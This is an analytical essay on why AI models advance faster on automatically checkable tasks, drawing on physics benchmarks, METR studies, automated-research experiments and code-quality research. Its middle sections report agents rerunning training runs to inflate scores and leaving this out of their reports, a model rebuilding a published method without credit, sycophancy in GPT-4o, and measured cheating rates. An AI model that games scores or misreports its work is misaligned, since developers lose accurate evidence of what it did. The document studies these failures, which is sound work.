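Programming has a close parallel to the proof checker. Video games are usually distributed as machine code, without the source code. To recover a version of the source, hobbyists write new code, compile it and compare the result with the original game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) notes that this work suits AI agents because the comparison can be automated. By then, hobbyists were using AI on projects that used to take volunteer teams years. The comparison doesn't test readability, though. Compilers discard comments and many names, so code that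 compiles to a perfect match can still be very hard to read.

Models have also improved quickly at games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Each run ends in a clear win or loss, but the player makes many choices before learning the result.

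### Physics problems with a faulty answer key

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The researchers wanted a program to mark the answers, but a formula can be written in many equivalent ways, so they gave a value for each quantity and asked for a number.

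With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, for less than $3 each on average. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, and GLM 5.3, the weakest of the five models, solved 21. Astra's score was lower at first. When the researchers and the specialists rechecked several answers they had marked wrong, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra was right in all of these cases.

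Several of the rejections were therefore errors in the key, while Astra had made one mistake. Once a model is this accurate, most of its apparent errors may be errors in the key, and training on that key would penalise the model for correct answers. The second look covered only problems on which Astra and the specialist disagreed, so it couldn't reveal mistakes they had both made.

A correct final number is also weak evidence that the argument behind it is sound. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored physics derivations part by part against rubrics. Five models got 49% to 68% of problems entirely right when they had to derive published results, and 19% to 74% when the problems changed the theoretical conditions. Tools helped four of the models complete more of the changed problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. The models and problems differed from those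 in *TheoPhysEval*, so the marking can't explain the whole gap in scores.

Chandra and colleagues observe that autonomous agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after a physicist has built a theory, chosen a question and turned it into something that can produce a number. In the researchers' experience, when a problem proves too hard, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting one. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. The researchers stress that they could not quantify these impressions and that colleagues may have had different experiences.

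### Open-ended research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which makes it harder to draw a sharp line between the two kinds of task.

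A model can improve on such tasks and still be far from useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had not seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and was told to beat a strong existing method.

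Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. But Sol's method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times.

Errors were visible in this task, because the agents could train a model with each idea and measure the result. But each check took time and money, and chance affected the score. Both agents exploited that noise by repeating nearly identical training runs. If such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points even when the method does nothing. The models' reasoning records show that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that some were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left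 them out.

Newer models had probably been trained on text about SDPO, but they still didn't match the published result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several experiments gave negative results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose answers cannot be measured by a single score, and asked an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to write a paper on each. One question was how to control a language model's persona, and the other was how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

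Reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They had also surveyed the literature, and their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But they tested on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the ideas when the results were weak. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for model use.

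These agents and Fable 5.1 behaved much like the manager in the hot stove effect, who drops a new process after one bad result. A quick experiment may fail because the idea is wrong or only because the experiment was too small, and the agents rarely collected the evidence needed to tell which.

The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer and to three outside reviewing tools. In 15 rounds, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed fatal and minor problems together, and the agents treated them as equally important. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

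Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide a training reward for research, because they seem better at judging papers than the agents are at writing them. But both papers in the experiment deserved rejection, so the results can't distinguish a good reviewer from one that rejects everything.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Beforehand, the median prediction from 12 collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, which was too pessimistic.

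Newer tests with other designs also found shortfalls. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, five models fell below the target in November 2026 on 25 machine-learning research tasks that required them to develop their own experiments and measures of success. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on rubrics based on Epoch's standards for its staff.

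AI can speed up research without doing all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's work on AI research. Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for this, because *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

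The estimate is compatible with the two rejected papers if AI development consists largely of engineering and improving scores on defined measures. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. If little of it does, skill at checkable tasks could advance the field considerably.

### Passing tests and producing usable work

Code written by an AI system can pass its tests and still need work before it is usable. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the attempts that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Even the code that passed every test lacked adequate tests of its own or had problems with documentation, formatting or general quality. METR estimated that a person would need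 20 to 30 minutes on average to make such code usable.

That model is now old, and newer ones may leave less to repair. Developers can also add automatic checks for some of the missing standards, such as formatting rules. It is much harder to check automatically whether a change will make the next change more difficult.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This suggests that the extra code was no more prone to obvious failure. But changes are reversed only when somebody notices a mistake and thinks it worth undoing, so the figure would miss code that works but is hard to maintain. The firm had also set a target for the number of proposed changes, which gave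 developers a reason to split one change into two.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Before a release, somebody also has to decide what to build, review the code and combine it with the rest of the software. If AI speeds up only the coding, those steps limit how much releases can increase. Downloads depend on whether anyone wants the product, which no test suite can measure, and on how many rival products appear at the same time.

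### Feedback that misled developers

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it put pleasing users ahead of giving good advice. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. OpenAI concluded that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process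 and released the update based on the test and trial results.

Even a larger trial could not have exposed the problem reliably, because it would have measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. The testers' unease came from a source other than that approval, though it was weaker evidence by the usual standards because only a few people felt it and they could not quantify it.

Models can also mislead developers by cheating on tasks, as they did in the controlled reward-hacking experiments. In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of test runs, across 25 scenarios, in which AI agents cheated.

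| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for Google's two models differ almost eightfold, so a developer's general approach to training can't fully explain how often its models cheat. The low rates also suggest that a capable model need not cheat often. These rates come from test scenarios, and ordinary users may see more or less cheating. They also count only the cheating that Gray Swan detected, so a model that cheated more subtly, for example by repeating training runs until one came out well, might look more honest than it was.

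The kind of task may matter as much as the model. Kirgis and colleagues searched their agents' code and records and found no significant reward hacking. The agents even dropped attractive claims in favour of negative results. A paper has no single score to raise, whereas the agents Owen and Bye describe could raise their score by trying again.

### Rival explanations

Besides good checkers, mathematics and programming have large public collections of text from which models can learn. In *TheoPhysEval*, most agents did about as well without web access as with it, and Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without it. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Gaps in the data could also help to explain the weakness in open-ended research, since published papers describe the approach that worked but seldom the ones the researcher abandoned,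 or how the researcher decided to abandon them.

Coding agents may also have improved first because companies worked on them hardest. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that AI companies have concentrated on automating engineering because they want to automate AI research before anything else. This explanation is hard to separate from the visibility of errors, since a company may invest in coding partly because it can see whether its model is improving.

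Progress is also easier to notice where researchers can score it, and benchmarks have the same gap here as in Wei's evidence. Existing scores can also be faulty. Mantell and Stewart report that three of four benchmarks that Epoch AI graded in October 2026 were flawed.

A deeper problem is that AI capability has no scale with equal units (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody can say whether going from 21 to 49 correct physics answers is a larger advance than going from 40% to 65% on a rubric for office work. Without a common unit, the claim that AI has advanced faster in one field than in another has no exact meaning.

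Comparisons within a field avoid some of these difficulties. In AI research, where the same companies invest in every part of the work, models match skilled people at coding but have not designed an evaluation that METR's staff would use. The two rejected papers came from agents that had handled all the engineering themselves. Physicists similarly report that models are better at calculating than at choosing what to calculate. Differences in investment between fields are therefore a less convincing explanation for these gaps, though companies could still have put more effort into the parts that are easier to check. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as how many reasonable options there are at each step.

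Most of these comparisons also measure how good models are at one moment, while the verifier's law is about how fast they improve. METR's finding of progress on hard-to-score tasks is one of the few results about speed, and it counts against the idea that models improve only on tasks that can be checked automatically. Repeating the same open-ended tests on successive models would provide more evidence, and both Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues plan to do this.
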